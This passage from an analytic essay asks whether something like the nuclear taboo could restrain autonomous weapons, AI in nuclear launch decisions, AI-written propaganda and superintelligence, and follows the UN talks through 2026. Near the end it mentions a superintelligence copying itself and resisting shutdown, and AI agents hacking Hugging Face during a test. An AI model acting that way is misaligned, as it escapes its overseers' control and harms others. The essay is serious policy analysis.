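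The antinuclear movement also benefited from public fear of fallout from tests, which reached the milk people gave their children, even in countries at peace. Autonomous weapons have so far threatened mostly soldiers and civilians in war zones, so most people in the countries that make them have no comparable reason to be afraid.

*Power politics* means states promote a norm because it would hurt their rivals, as the Soviet Union did when it campaigned against nuclear use. The number of states supporting a ban on autonomous weapons rose from 5 in 2014 to 26 in April 2018. Loke judged that China was the only one of the 26 that could produce the weapons by itself. At the April 2018 talks, China said it was willing to negotiate a short agreement banning their use. On the same day, its air force announced plans to explore fully autonomous drone swarms. Loke, citing the China specialist Elsa Kania,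 suggested that China may have wanted to pressure states that are more sensitive to public opinion.

This resembles Soviet conduct in the 1950s, but China had less to gain from a ban than the Soviet Union, with its larger army, had from a nuclear ban. According to a dataset that Loke cites, China was already one of the three countries with the most weapons that had autonomous features, so a real ban would have restricted its forces too. China offered to ban only the use of the weapons, so it could have kept developing them. China abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023.

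*Categorisation* means getting people to see a weapon as different in kind from other weapons. Truman did this when he took the bomb out of military custody, and the UN did it with the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". Campaigners tried to do the same for autonomous weapons with the name "killer robots". By 2018 the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher Toby Walsh were also calling them weapons of mass destruction, a phrase the institute's 2015 open letter had not used. They reasoned that a few people can launch a great many weapons at once if the weapons need no individual supervision.

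Loke thought this pathway the most doubtful, because autonomous weapons lack the "all-or-nothing" character of nuclear ones. A nuclear explosion is unlike any other, and anyone can recognise it. A missile that chose its own target does the same damage as one a person aimed, and the two differ in their software and in what the operator did beforehand. Loke also feared that the stigma would attach only to humanoid robots from films, while armies kept adding autonomy to ordinary weapons. This is the permissive effect that Tannenwald saw in the 1991 Gulf War.

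Loke therefore found the beginnings of a taboo in civil society and power politics, but little in categorisation. The dissertation ends by recommending a new UN commission on autonomous weapons, partly because founding one would itself mark them as a separate problem, as the UN Atomic Energy Commission had done for atomic weapons.

### Lessons from nuclear arms control

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) drew on nuclear history more broadly and reached a more hopeful conclusion about norms. Maas argued that norms can slow or counter the spread of a weapon once they are built into institutions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, gave governments that had decided against the bomb a way to commit themselves and to monitor their neighbours.

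Maas also argues that organised communities of experts can start arms control. Pugwash, the scientists' network, brought together people from both sides of the Cold War to discuss technical problems when their governments would not. The 272 experts of 2013 might become such a community for AI. But they would need counterparts inside the governments that build the weapons, and the American, Russian and Chinese governments all have strong reasons to listen to other advisers.

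The remaining lesson, about accidents, is awkward for the campaign. Maas borrows the idea of a *normal accident* from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complicated system whose parts react to one another quickly, small faults combine in unforeseen ways before anyone can step in. Accidents are "normal" in such a system because its design makes them likely, however careful the staff are. Maas concludes that many military uses of AI will remain prone to such accidents, and that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

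Loke gives a civilian example of how this could happen. In May 2010 automated trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones share index fell 573 points in five minutes. Two armies' autonomous systems could react to each other in the same way, perhaps after one mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket. People who supervise a computer also tend to trust its suggestions and stop looking for reasons to doubt them, which is known as *automation bias*.

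If Maas is right, a taboo on weapons without human control would leave much of the danger in place. An army could respect the taboo completely by keeping a human operator for every weapon, and still blunder into a war. That would weaken any claim that the taboo would keep people safe as nuclear non-use has, though it wouldn't affect the moral objection to letting machines kill, which is about who decides.

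### Whether stigma leads to a ban

Solovyeva and Hynek argue that the campaign may have frightened people so effectively that it made a ban less likely, a problem they call *over-securitization*. To securitize an issue is to persuade people that it threatens their security and needs urgent action. In their view, the campaign did this by bringing in an ever wider range of supporters ("hybridization") and by deepening people's sense of danger ("grafting"). It succeeded in both respects. Its supporters included more than twenty Nobel peace laureates, thousands of experts and a good number of governments.

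Autonomous weapons are a complicated category, perhaps the most complicated that a disarmament campaign has taken on. Campaigners had to simplify it, and popular culture supplied the killer machines of *The Terminator*. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that this image distorted the public's idea of the weapons and let opponents dismiss the whole demand. Campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had also relied on strong stigma, and each got its treaty in much less than ten years, while the campaign against killer robots still had none after ten.

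A weakness of the comparison is that the weapons differ in military value. Loke's table lists that value as low for blinding lasers, moderate for landmines and high for autonomous weapons. Governments may have given up the lasers quickly because they hardly wanted them, and may have refused to give up autonomous weapons because they wanted them much more. If so, a calmer campaign that didn't use robots from films would have faced the same refusal.

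A defender of the taboo argument can also reply that the campaign should be judged by whether leaders come to feel that they can't use the weapon, or can't be seen to use it, rather than by whether it wins a treaty. The nuclear powers have never accepted a treaty against using their weapons, and the taboo Tannenwald describes formed anyway. On that view, the campaign could be building a norm even if the talks in Geneva fail every year.

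This reply shows that a taboo is still possible, but Solovyeva and Hynek's point about distortion applies to norms as well as treaties. They exclude most existing weapons from their definition of autonomous weapons because these only follow a script, however elaborate. If people's revulsion is directed at a thinking machine that hunts humans, even strong revulsion may not restrain a general who deploys a drone with a target-recognition program, because he may never feel that it concerns him.

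They propose instead a debate among experts that aims first for what all sides can accept. This is close to Maas's idea of expert communities, and the UN talks since then give some indication of how well such a debate might work.

### Norms that armies make for themselves

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) argues that what armies do can shape a norm before people debate it. Campaigners and diplomats tend to assume that the debate comes first and that armies then obey the norm or break it. The paper distinguishes *fundamental norms*, which concern what is morally or legally right and are debated in public, from *procedural norms*, which concern what works within an organisation. An army's procedural norms include efficiency, obedience to orders and the survival of its own troops.

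Procedural norms grow out of practice. Engineers design a weapon, officers test it, and soldiers develop a routine for using it. Other armies see an advantage and copy the routine. It eventually becomes standard, and officials start to describe it as proper as well as useful. Nobody has to win an argument for this to happen, and most of it happens out of public view.

The proposal's main example is the American use of armed drones after 2001. Many of the strikes had a doubtful legal basis, but drones protected American troops and seemed precise. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of the strikes. Other governments could then cite the American precedent.

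Bode and Huelss expected several pressures to make weapons more autonomous. Requiring a human to approve each attack slows the weapon down, and the radio link between operator and weapon is open to interference. Military planners may also expect machines to cost less than soldiers over time, because veterans need medical care and disability payments for decades. Each is a reason to reduce the human role a little, with no obvious moment at which anyone decides to remove it.

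Practice can also settle what an agreed rule means. Almost everyone at the UN talks has been able to support "human control" in some form, but the roboticist Noel Sharkey describes five levels of it. At one level, a person deliberates about a particular target before starting an attack. At another, a program picks the target and gives the person a limited time to veto it. If armies get used to the short veto, "human control" will come to mean that, even if diplomats meant something else.

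Armies also have procedural reasons for restraint, an objection that Bode and Huelss concede. Military organisations are built around control, and officers don't want a weapon that may hit their own side. The American armed forces cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after investing heavily in them, and one study found a "cultural disinclination" among them to hand attack decisions to software.

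The nuclear taboo suggests another answer, because it formed despite contrary practice. In the 1950s the American military trained with nuclear weapons, stationed them abroad and had a written policy of treating them like other munitions, but it did not fire one at an enemy. In Tannenwald's account, repeated non-use hardened into an obligation, so the weapons did not become ordinary. Bode and Huelss describe much the same process in reverse, in which repeated use makes a weapon acceptable. The prospects for a taboo on autonomous weapons therefore depend heavily on whether armies have already begun to use them, and whether anyone treats that use as a scandal.

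### Libya and later wars

The first widely discussed case came from Libya. In March 2021 the UN panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo there reported on fighting in 2020, when the Tripoli government's forces pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel's list of weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. The panel classed it as a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data connection to their operator.

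The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or establish that one had picked its target without a person's approval. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to. So the attack in Libya may have been the first autonomous attack on human beings, or an ordinary remote-controlled one.

This is a discouraging start for a proposed taboo. If the attack was autonomous, the public learned of it a year later, from a report about something else, and no government faced noticeable consequences. Loke rates the difficulty of establishing deployment as "moderate", which seems too low. An attack that nobody knows about can't provoke the outcry that Eisenhower and Nixon feared.

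The Libyan case fits Bode and Huelss's theory fairly well, since the weapon reached the battlefield while diplomats were still discussing what to call it. It also supports part of Solovyeva and Hynek's theory, because a small drone with four rotors looks nothing like a Terminator. But the company's denial is slight evidence the other way. Manufacturers normally boast about what their products can do, yet STM stressed the operator's role, which suggests that it saw some disgrace, or at least some commercial risk, in a machine that kills on its own.

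Autonomy has become more common in later wars, but what counts as an autonomous weapon isn't much clearer. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links that drones depend on, as Bode and Huelss's argument would predict. Developers have responded with software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight after an operator has chosen the target. Such a drone isn't fully autonomous, because a person chose the target, but it can finish the attack without contact with the operator, and a further software change could let it select the target itself.

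Reports from November 2026 differ on how widely autonomous weapons are used. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes a growing deployment of these weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones, but not yet on a wide scale. Deen probably counts drones more loosely, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, nobody can say with confidence how often armies have used the weapons that the campaign opposes, whereas the number of times a state has used a nuclear weapon in war is well known.

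If the more cautious report is right, the practice is not yet routine, so there may still be time to establish a norm. But these weapons can no longer have a clean record of non-use, which contributed much to the nuclear taboo.

### The UN talks to the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members agreed in November 2013 to hold talks and met informally in each of the next three years. In December 2016 they set up a formal group of government experts. A meeting in 2017 was cancelled for lack of money, and the group first met that November. Twenty-six states wanted a ban by April 2018, but France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States had explicitly refused to negotiate new law.

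Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The CCW's record is therefore a poor measure of world opinion, but it does show whether stigma has reached the governments with the most to lose from an agreement, which are the ones a taboo would have to restrain.

The UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority, adopted one on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and Russia against. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's members, have backed a resolution on the subject. These resolutions aren't binding, so a state can vote for one without giving up any weapons.

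António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. Early that September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that American and Russian opposition had made diplomats doubt that the expert group would agree on anything. The next day, the group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country had overseen the talks, announced that 128 countries had accepted it, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaign groups still accused leading countries of stalling.

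The September text gives some support to Solovyeva and Hynek's preferred approach. Years of discussion among officials had produced a definition that even Russia and the United States would accept, which public alarm had not done. The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November was to decide what to do about the weapons that met the definition.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference open negotiations on rules. Deen reported that Guterres asked delegates for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. On the last day, it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Members instead agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"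 by 2028. Løvold points out that this instrument has no clear content or settled legal status.

ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that others might view it less favourably. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, lamented a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

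The November result counts against both strategies. Strong stigma did not change the position of Russia or the United States. The quieter approach has not yet produced any rules either, because the governments could all agree on very little. The simplest explanation, which relies on neither theory of campaigning, is that a few governments want these weapons and have a veto.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate one without the states that don't. Governments did this outside the CCW for landmines and cluster munitions, and through the General Assembly for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Such a treaty would probably not bind the leading makers of autonomous weapons. It might still put pressure on them, as the General Assembly's resolutions against nuclear use did from 1961 on American officials, who worried about allies and neutral countries that might side with Moscow.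 Russia does not seem to have had a similar worry when it rejected the word "negotiate" in front of more than 120 governments.

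## Whether a clear line can be drawn around forbidden AI

The UN talks of autumn 2026 produced a definition of lethal autonomous weapons but no rule about them. A definition matters to a taboo as well as to a treaty, because people can condemn an act only if they recognise it. The AI argument's third premise is that the processes behind the nuclear taboo can work on some AI systems. That depends partly on whether people can distinguish those systems from other AI as clearly as they distinguish nuclear weapons from other weapons.

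### Why "none" is easier to keep than "only small ones"

Schelling explained why some limits hold between enemies and others don't in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), long before his Nobel lecture on non-use. He described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People chose the booth because they expected the other person to choose it too, not because it had any special merit as a meeting place. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*.

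Enemies at war face a similar puzzle when both want to limit the fighting but can't easily negotiate or trust each other's promises. Each has to guess which limit the other will notice and respect. "No nuclear weapons" is an obvious candidate, whereas "only small nuclear weapons" requires someone to decide how small. One kiloton is no more natural a ceiling than two or five, and a government that had just fired a one-kiloton warhead would struggle to convince its enemy that it meant to stop there. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling made the same point about poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and in what circumstances.

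The nuclear taboo covers even warheads weaker than the largest conventional bombs, so a prohibition does not have to match how much harm each weapon can do. Campaigners for AI restraint therefore need not find the exact point at which a system becomes dangerous. A somewhat arbitrary line would work if rivals recognised it without discussion. But even a carefully reasoned line may fail if it falls somewhere along a continuum, because each side can place it slightly differently.

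### Value, horror and workable rules

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied attempts to restrict weapons, from the crossbow to cluster munitions. They argue that success depends on how desirable and how feasible restraint is.

Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the risk of destabilising a crisis. Military value matters most. Bullets that leave glass in the body are easy to give up because ordinary bullets disable a soldier just as well. Surgeons also struggle to remove the glass, which X-rays don't show.

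The feasibility of a ban depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can detect violations, and how many states have to cooperate. An earlier ban on something similar also helps. Legal status seems to matter little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. That suits the taboo argument, which relies more on a norm than on a treaty.

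The history supports Schelling's view on clarity. Complete bans, such as those on blinding lasers and chemical weapons, have mostly held, whereas rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances tended to fail in wartime. For example, maritime law once required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which left them exposed even to lightly armed vessels. Germany and Britain entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities. But Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then launched the Blitz.

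Scharre and Lamberth illustrate desirability mainly by contrasting nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible but also uniquely effective, and Scharre and Lamberth think this is why nuclear disarmament has failed. Gas has some military value too, since it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. But most states have stopped using it because this advantage does not outweigh the suffering and the risk of retaliation in kind.

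This contrast is between a failure to stop states from owning nuclear weapons and a success in stopping most states from using chemical ones. Judged by use alone, nuclear weapons have the better record despite their greater military value, since chemical weapons have still been used, for example by Syria's government against its own people. High military value therefore need not rule out a norm on AI, at least if the norm concerns use.

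Scharre and Lamberth are less hopeful about moral feeling. They argue that in the heat of war, fear of reprisal restrains armies and international disgrace does not. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it. American nuclear restraint in Vietnam seems to have owed little to fear of nuclear retaliation, which counts against their argument as a general rule. Both reprisal and disgrace, though, require someone to notice the violation.

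### The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology

A common objection is that AI is not a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth liken it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Armies use it to predict when a vehicle will need repair, to process images and to speed up planning. A rule of "no AI" is therefore much less clear than "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industry. Nobody could have said whether a civilian railway that carried troops would break such a promise. AI is also widely available, so a rule would need the cooperation of many states and companies, whereas some Cold War treaties needed only the two superpowers to agree.

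Scharre and Lamberth reply that states have restricted particular uses of a general technology before. Governments banned exploding bullets and poison gas without restricting chemistry, and they tried to regulate submarine warfare without limiting engines. Some of these rules failed, but not because submarines were hard to define. The nuclear taboo also applies to a particular use, so hospitals and power stations can use nuclear technology without breaking it.

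This is a good reply, but it only helps if the forbidden act is itself distinct. People can easily tell a gas attack from the rest of chemistry. An act that is wrong only because software performed it, and not a person, may look exactly like a permitted one. A proposed line therefore has to pass three tests. People must be able to define the act, outsiders must be able to see when someone commits it, and states must be able to avoid it without giving up uses they already accept. The nuclear line passes all three, while each of the AI lines has difficulty with at least one:

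| Forbidden act | Definable? | Visible when crossed? | Separable from accepted uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a nuclear weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human | Partly | Rarely | Only with exceptions |
| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Yes, for the final order | No | Yes, for the final order |
| Using language models for covert propaganda | Roughly | Rarely | Barely |

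### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that diplomats were wrong to try to define a category of autonomous weapons. Arms control usually begins with an object, such as a landmine, which states can then count or ban. But engineers could add autonomy to almost any weapon, and nobody can tell from the outside how far a weapon depends on its operator.

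Sauer prefers to look at what the machine does. In an attack, a person or machine has to find a target, fix its position, track it, select it, engage it and assess the result. Software already performs some of these steps in many weapons. The controversy is mainly about letting it select and engage targets.

Some weapons already do both. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal, then attacks the source without human supervision. Defensive systems such as Phalanx and Patriot can fire at incoming missiles without human input. Such systems have been in service for decades and protect soldiers' lives. Some governments tried to keep them out of the debate by calling them "automatic" rather than "autonomous", but engineers have no agreed distinction between the two words.

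A strict line would therefore forbid equipment that armed forces rely on and few people find objectionable. Exceptions for such equipment would give the line the same weakness as "only small ones", because states would have to agree on how far each exception went.

Sauer proposes requiring human control instead of banning a category of weapons. States would commit to keeping meaningful human control over the use of force, and what this required would depend on the circumstances. A frigate could let its guns fire by themselves for a short time at missiles over open sea, while a tank in a city would need a person who understood the situation to trigger every shell. Sauer suggests states first agree on shared language, then study particular weapons and scenarios together, and finally write standards for different cases.

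This approach fits the technology much better than a ban does, but it loses most of what makes a focal point work. Two enemies could both understand "no gas" without communicating, but they are unlikely to agree, separately and in the middle of a war, on how much a tank's gunner needs to know about a street. Scharre and Lamberth's history suggests that such rules are the kind that fail under pressure.

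The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions offer a possible compromise. Each contains a flat prohibition, with the complications left to the definitions. Scharre and Lamberth take this as a sign that the drafters understood how a complete ban helps to stigmatise a weapon. A rule that only a person may decide to kill a person would be short enough to work the same way. It would also fit Sauer's observation that the debate began with worries about machines that attack people, not missiles. Even this rule might need an exception. Sauer would accept that a ship's crew under heavy attack from missiles and manned aircraft might rely on automatic fire to survive.

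The text that AFP reported in September 2026 shows that states could agree on a definition, but a definition does not let outsiders see a weapon's software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could check compliance through intrusive inspections, limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as size and payload, or restrictions on computing hardware. Inspections would probably be the most informative, but a drone that passed one could receive new software the next day. This is a serious weakness for a taboo, because investigators may be unable to tell whether a person chose the target, as with the Harop attack in Nagorno-Karabakh.

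### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

A rule that AI must never decide to launch nuclear weapons comes much closer to Schelling's ideal, because it is short and seems to allow no degrees at the moment of launch. Hardly anyone wants to break it. Sauer found practically no calls to hand this decision to a machine, apart from a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin arguing that the United States needed an automated "dead hand".

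France, Britain and the United States publicly endorsed the rule in 2022, in a joint document submitted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paul Dean, an American arms control official, later urged China and Russia to make the same promise, according to Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that the American and Chinese leaders jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" on 16 November 2024. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, lists the United States, France, Britain and China, but not Russia, as nuclear powers that have made such statements.

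In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball described a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Kimball added that governments had agreed no definitions, rules or means of holding one another to account, and that the nuclear powers had not held sustained talks about how to apply the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) had found that states' positions were unclear and that states shared no understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) still called for agreements to turn the broad principle into working safeguards.

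The wording is a problem because a launch decision begins well before the final order. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track missiles. AI could change how officials receive and check that information. A president could keep sole control of the order while software shaped everything he knew about the attack. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could help to cause a nuclear war by worsening people's mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will receive a menu of options written by an algorithm, and Payne's simulations suggest that such a menu might include nuclear strikes.

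A false alarm in 1983 shows why the earlier stages matter. When a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the report to be false and told his superiors so. Sauer notes that he relied partly on a gut feeling and partly on his experience of a system he did not fully trust. His doubt about the machine's warning helped, but he was not deciding whether to launch, so a promise about the final decision would not clearly protect that kind of judgement. A rule that did protect it would have to specify how much automation is acceptable in early warning, which is again a question of degree.

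Outsiders would also find violations very hard to detect. Everyone would know that a missile had been launched, but not whether a person or a program had given the order. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, stresses how hard it would be to verify an agreement and recommends that states limit themselves. Self-restraint may be enough for now, because leaders would give up power by handing the launch decision to a program.

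For the same reason, the promise is weak evidence of a norm. Governments have so far given up almost nothing to keep it, and Scharre and Lamberth would expect agreement to come easily where military value is low. A harder test would come if a government began to fear that an enemy could kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, because an automated launch system would then look useful. Kimball proposes that the major nuclear powers formally commit to human control, and that their experts discuss automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. States would find both easier to adopt before that fear takes hold.

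### Language models and covert propaganda

The nuclear taboo has also served as a precedent outside the military. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023), Goldstein and colleagues examined how propagandists might use language models in covert campaigns to sway public opinion. They considered whether a norm might discourage this, and cited Tannenwald's work on nuclear weapons.

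A norm against using AI for covert propaganda would have to separate it from ordinary persuasion. A ministry that uses a language model to draft a press release deceives nobody, so the offence must lie in hiding who is speaking. Governments did that long before AI, so supporters of the norm would have to explain why a fake letter to a newspaper is worse when software writes it. The best answer is probably scale, since a language model can produce thousands of such letters cheaply. But scale is a matter of degree, and no particular number of fake letters is a natural limit.

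Readers usually can't tell when someone crosses this line. Goldstein and colleagues discuss having developers spread specially marked, or "radioactive", data online so that models trained on it produce detectable output. Methods existed for images, but it was unclear whether they would work for text. Watching computing centres would not solve the problem either, because outsiders had little way of telling whether an organisation that bought a lot of computing power meant to train a language model or run climate simulations.

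Goldstein and colleagues see some promise in norms among the companies that supply the models. A company can ask customers what they intend to do, limit how much text they generate or serve only institutions it trusts. By 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 had begun to write common guidelines. But a strict company may lose customers to a lax one, and propagandists can avoid these companies altogether if a freely available model is good enough.

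The line against AI propaganda is the weakest of the three proposed. A norm among suppliers could still make propaganda more expensive, but it would be quite unlike the nuclear taboo, which restrains the governments that own the weapon. The governments most likely to run covert propaganda campaigns are also among those best able to get around restrictions on models and hardware.

### Chesterman's two readings of a red line

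*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would mainly enforce a few red lines, activities that every state would have to prohibit, and would not try to regulate AI in general. The most important red line would be a ban on the "weaponization" of AI. Chesterman interprets this term narrowly to cover lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and broadly to cover any AI system that poses a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable.

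Chesterman sees no reason why states could not achieve the narrow ban, provided it bound rivals equally. States have already accepted limits on chemical, biological and blinding weapons. But a reciprocal ban requires each side to know whether the other is obeying it, which is difficult because autonomy is hard to see.

Another red line that Chesterman proposes might help with this. States would have to prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that could not be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. Chesterman compares this to the transponders that identify aircraft in flight. If AI systems carried an equivalent, investigators could establish whose system had caused harm, but not whether a person had approved a particular attack. A government planning a secret violation probably would not obey the rule, and Chesterman concedes that finding those responsible for rogue systems may be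 impossible.

The broad reading is harder to turn into a focal point because it forbids a property of a system rather than an act. No visible event marks when a system becomes uncontrollable, and experts can disagree about whether a risk is "real" as long as nothing has gone wrong.

In 2021 Chesterman saw no immediate danger of this kind. Chesterman thought the most realistic prospect was that states would accept the principle of human control and periodically review whether to limit further research. The danger now looks closer. Kimball reports that in July 2026 leading technologists warned that they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up AI development so much that people couldn't understand or control the results. Periodic reviews would let governments respond to such warnings, but each review would also move the line, and rivals can't settle on a moving line without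 negotiation.

The broad reading also rules out the best reply to the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, which is that a norm can forbid a particular use without forbidding the technology itself. People who fear uncontrollable systems want nobody to build them, so a norm against particular uses would not be enough.

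## Norms against use and norms against building

The nuclear powers kept building bombs throughout the decades in which the nuclear taboo grew stronger. This did not break the taboo, which forbids only the use of nuclear weapons. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other, according to Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk and wrote about the spread of the bomb for the magazine Asterisk.

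A norm against use alone would come too late for people who fear superintelligence. They need the AI argument's fourth premise, that a norm can cover building as well as use. The nuclear taboo provides no evidence for that premise, so the evidence has to come from other cases in which people held back from making something.

### A stored warhead and a running model

Before a nuclear warhead can destroy a city, a leader has to order its use, and other people have to unlock, load and launch it. A norm against use works by influencing these people, any of whom might refuse. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that a nuclear weapon is an instrument and not an agent because it can't improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown, whereas a superintelligent system could do all three.

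A trained AI model is also inert while it is a file on a disk, although it is far easier to steal than a warhead because a thief can simply copy it. It differs from a warhead once a company runs it, because a running model takes in information, works out what to do next and, if it has access to other software, does it. Harm can follow without anyone deciding to attack. Aguirre (2026) recalled in *Statement* that in the summer of 2026 AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. A norm against releasing dangerous systems to the public would not have applied to that test.

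It is hard to say when the "use" of such a system begins. Companies run models internally before they sell them, and training often involves running the model on tasks and adjusting it according to the results. A norm that applied only from release would not cover any of this. A norm against running the system at all would cover it, but a company has little reason to build a model it is not allowed to run, so in practice that norm comes close to a ban on building.

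The contrast isn't absolute. Stored warheads also carry a risk of accidents and false alarms, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and people routinely run today's AI models without disaster. Browne argues that running a superintelligence would be different because nobody could control it. If someone could, it would be a tool, however powerful, and a norm about its uses might be enough. So disagreement about whether to forbid building one often comes from disagreement about whether engineers can solve the problem of control.

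### How the bomb stayed with nine states

The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons is the obvious candidate for a norm against building that worked. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, and after India's test in 1974 the CIA listed ten more potential nuclear powers. Since then only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads.

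Robichaud gives several practical reasons why more countries didn't build nuclear weapons. The superpowers protected allies that gave up the idea of a bomb. Exporting countries restricted sales of sensitive equipment and required inspections. Countries that cheated risked sanctions or attack, such as Israel's air strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. But Robichaud thinks the norm against building the weapons may have mattered more than any of these. Under a basic inspection agreement, inspectors see only the sites and materials that a government declares, so the system relies on most governments not wanting to cheat.

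A system with such large gaps must depend on what governments want, but governments can lose interest in the bomb for reasons other than morality. American pressure, more than conscience, ended the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. A state also needs a bomb less when its neighbours have promised not to get one, and the nuclear-weapon-free zones, beginning with Latin America's in 1967, gave states that assurance. The norm surely helped, because a promise is easier to keep when almost everyone else has made it. In the hardest cases, though, pressure and protection seem to have been the main reasons for restraint.

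Even if the norm deserves most of the credit, it applies poorly to superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the nuclear states kept their weapons and other states got access to nuclear power as compensation. A treaty on superintelligence could offer similar compensation by sharing the benefits of safer AI, but it could not exempt any state, because even one uncontrollable system would be unacceptable.

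The nuclear taboo also strengthened the norm against acquiring the bomb, since building one seemed wrong partly because using one did. Robichaud links the two norms closely, because leaders who learned what had happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki often recoiled and looked for security elsewhere. No comparable norm against using superintelligence exists, so building it would have to seem wrong in itself.

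The treaty also allows members to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so a country can obey it and still come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon. A ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness if companies could build everything just short of superintelligence.

### Biological weapons and Soviet cheating

The ban on biological weapons is closer to what opponents of superintelligence want. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling them, and it exempts no country.

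Revulsion at deliberately spreading disease helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, but the weapons' low military value probably mattered more. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, and his administration saw little military use for germ weapons. Britain, which proposed the convention, said verification wasn't technically possible, and the Americans, who had already disarmed, did not press for it. The convention therefore has no inspectors.

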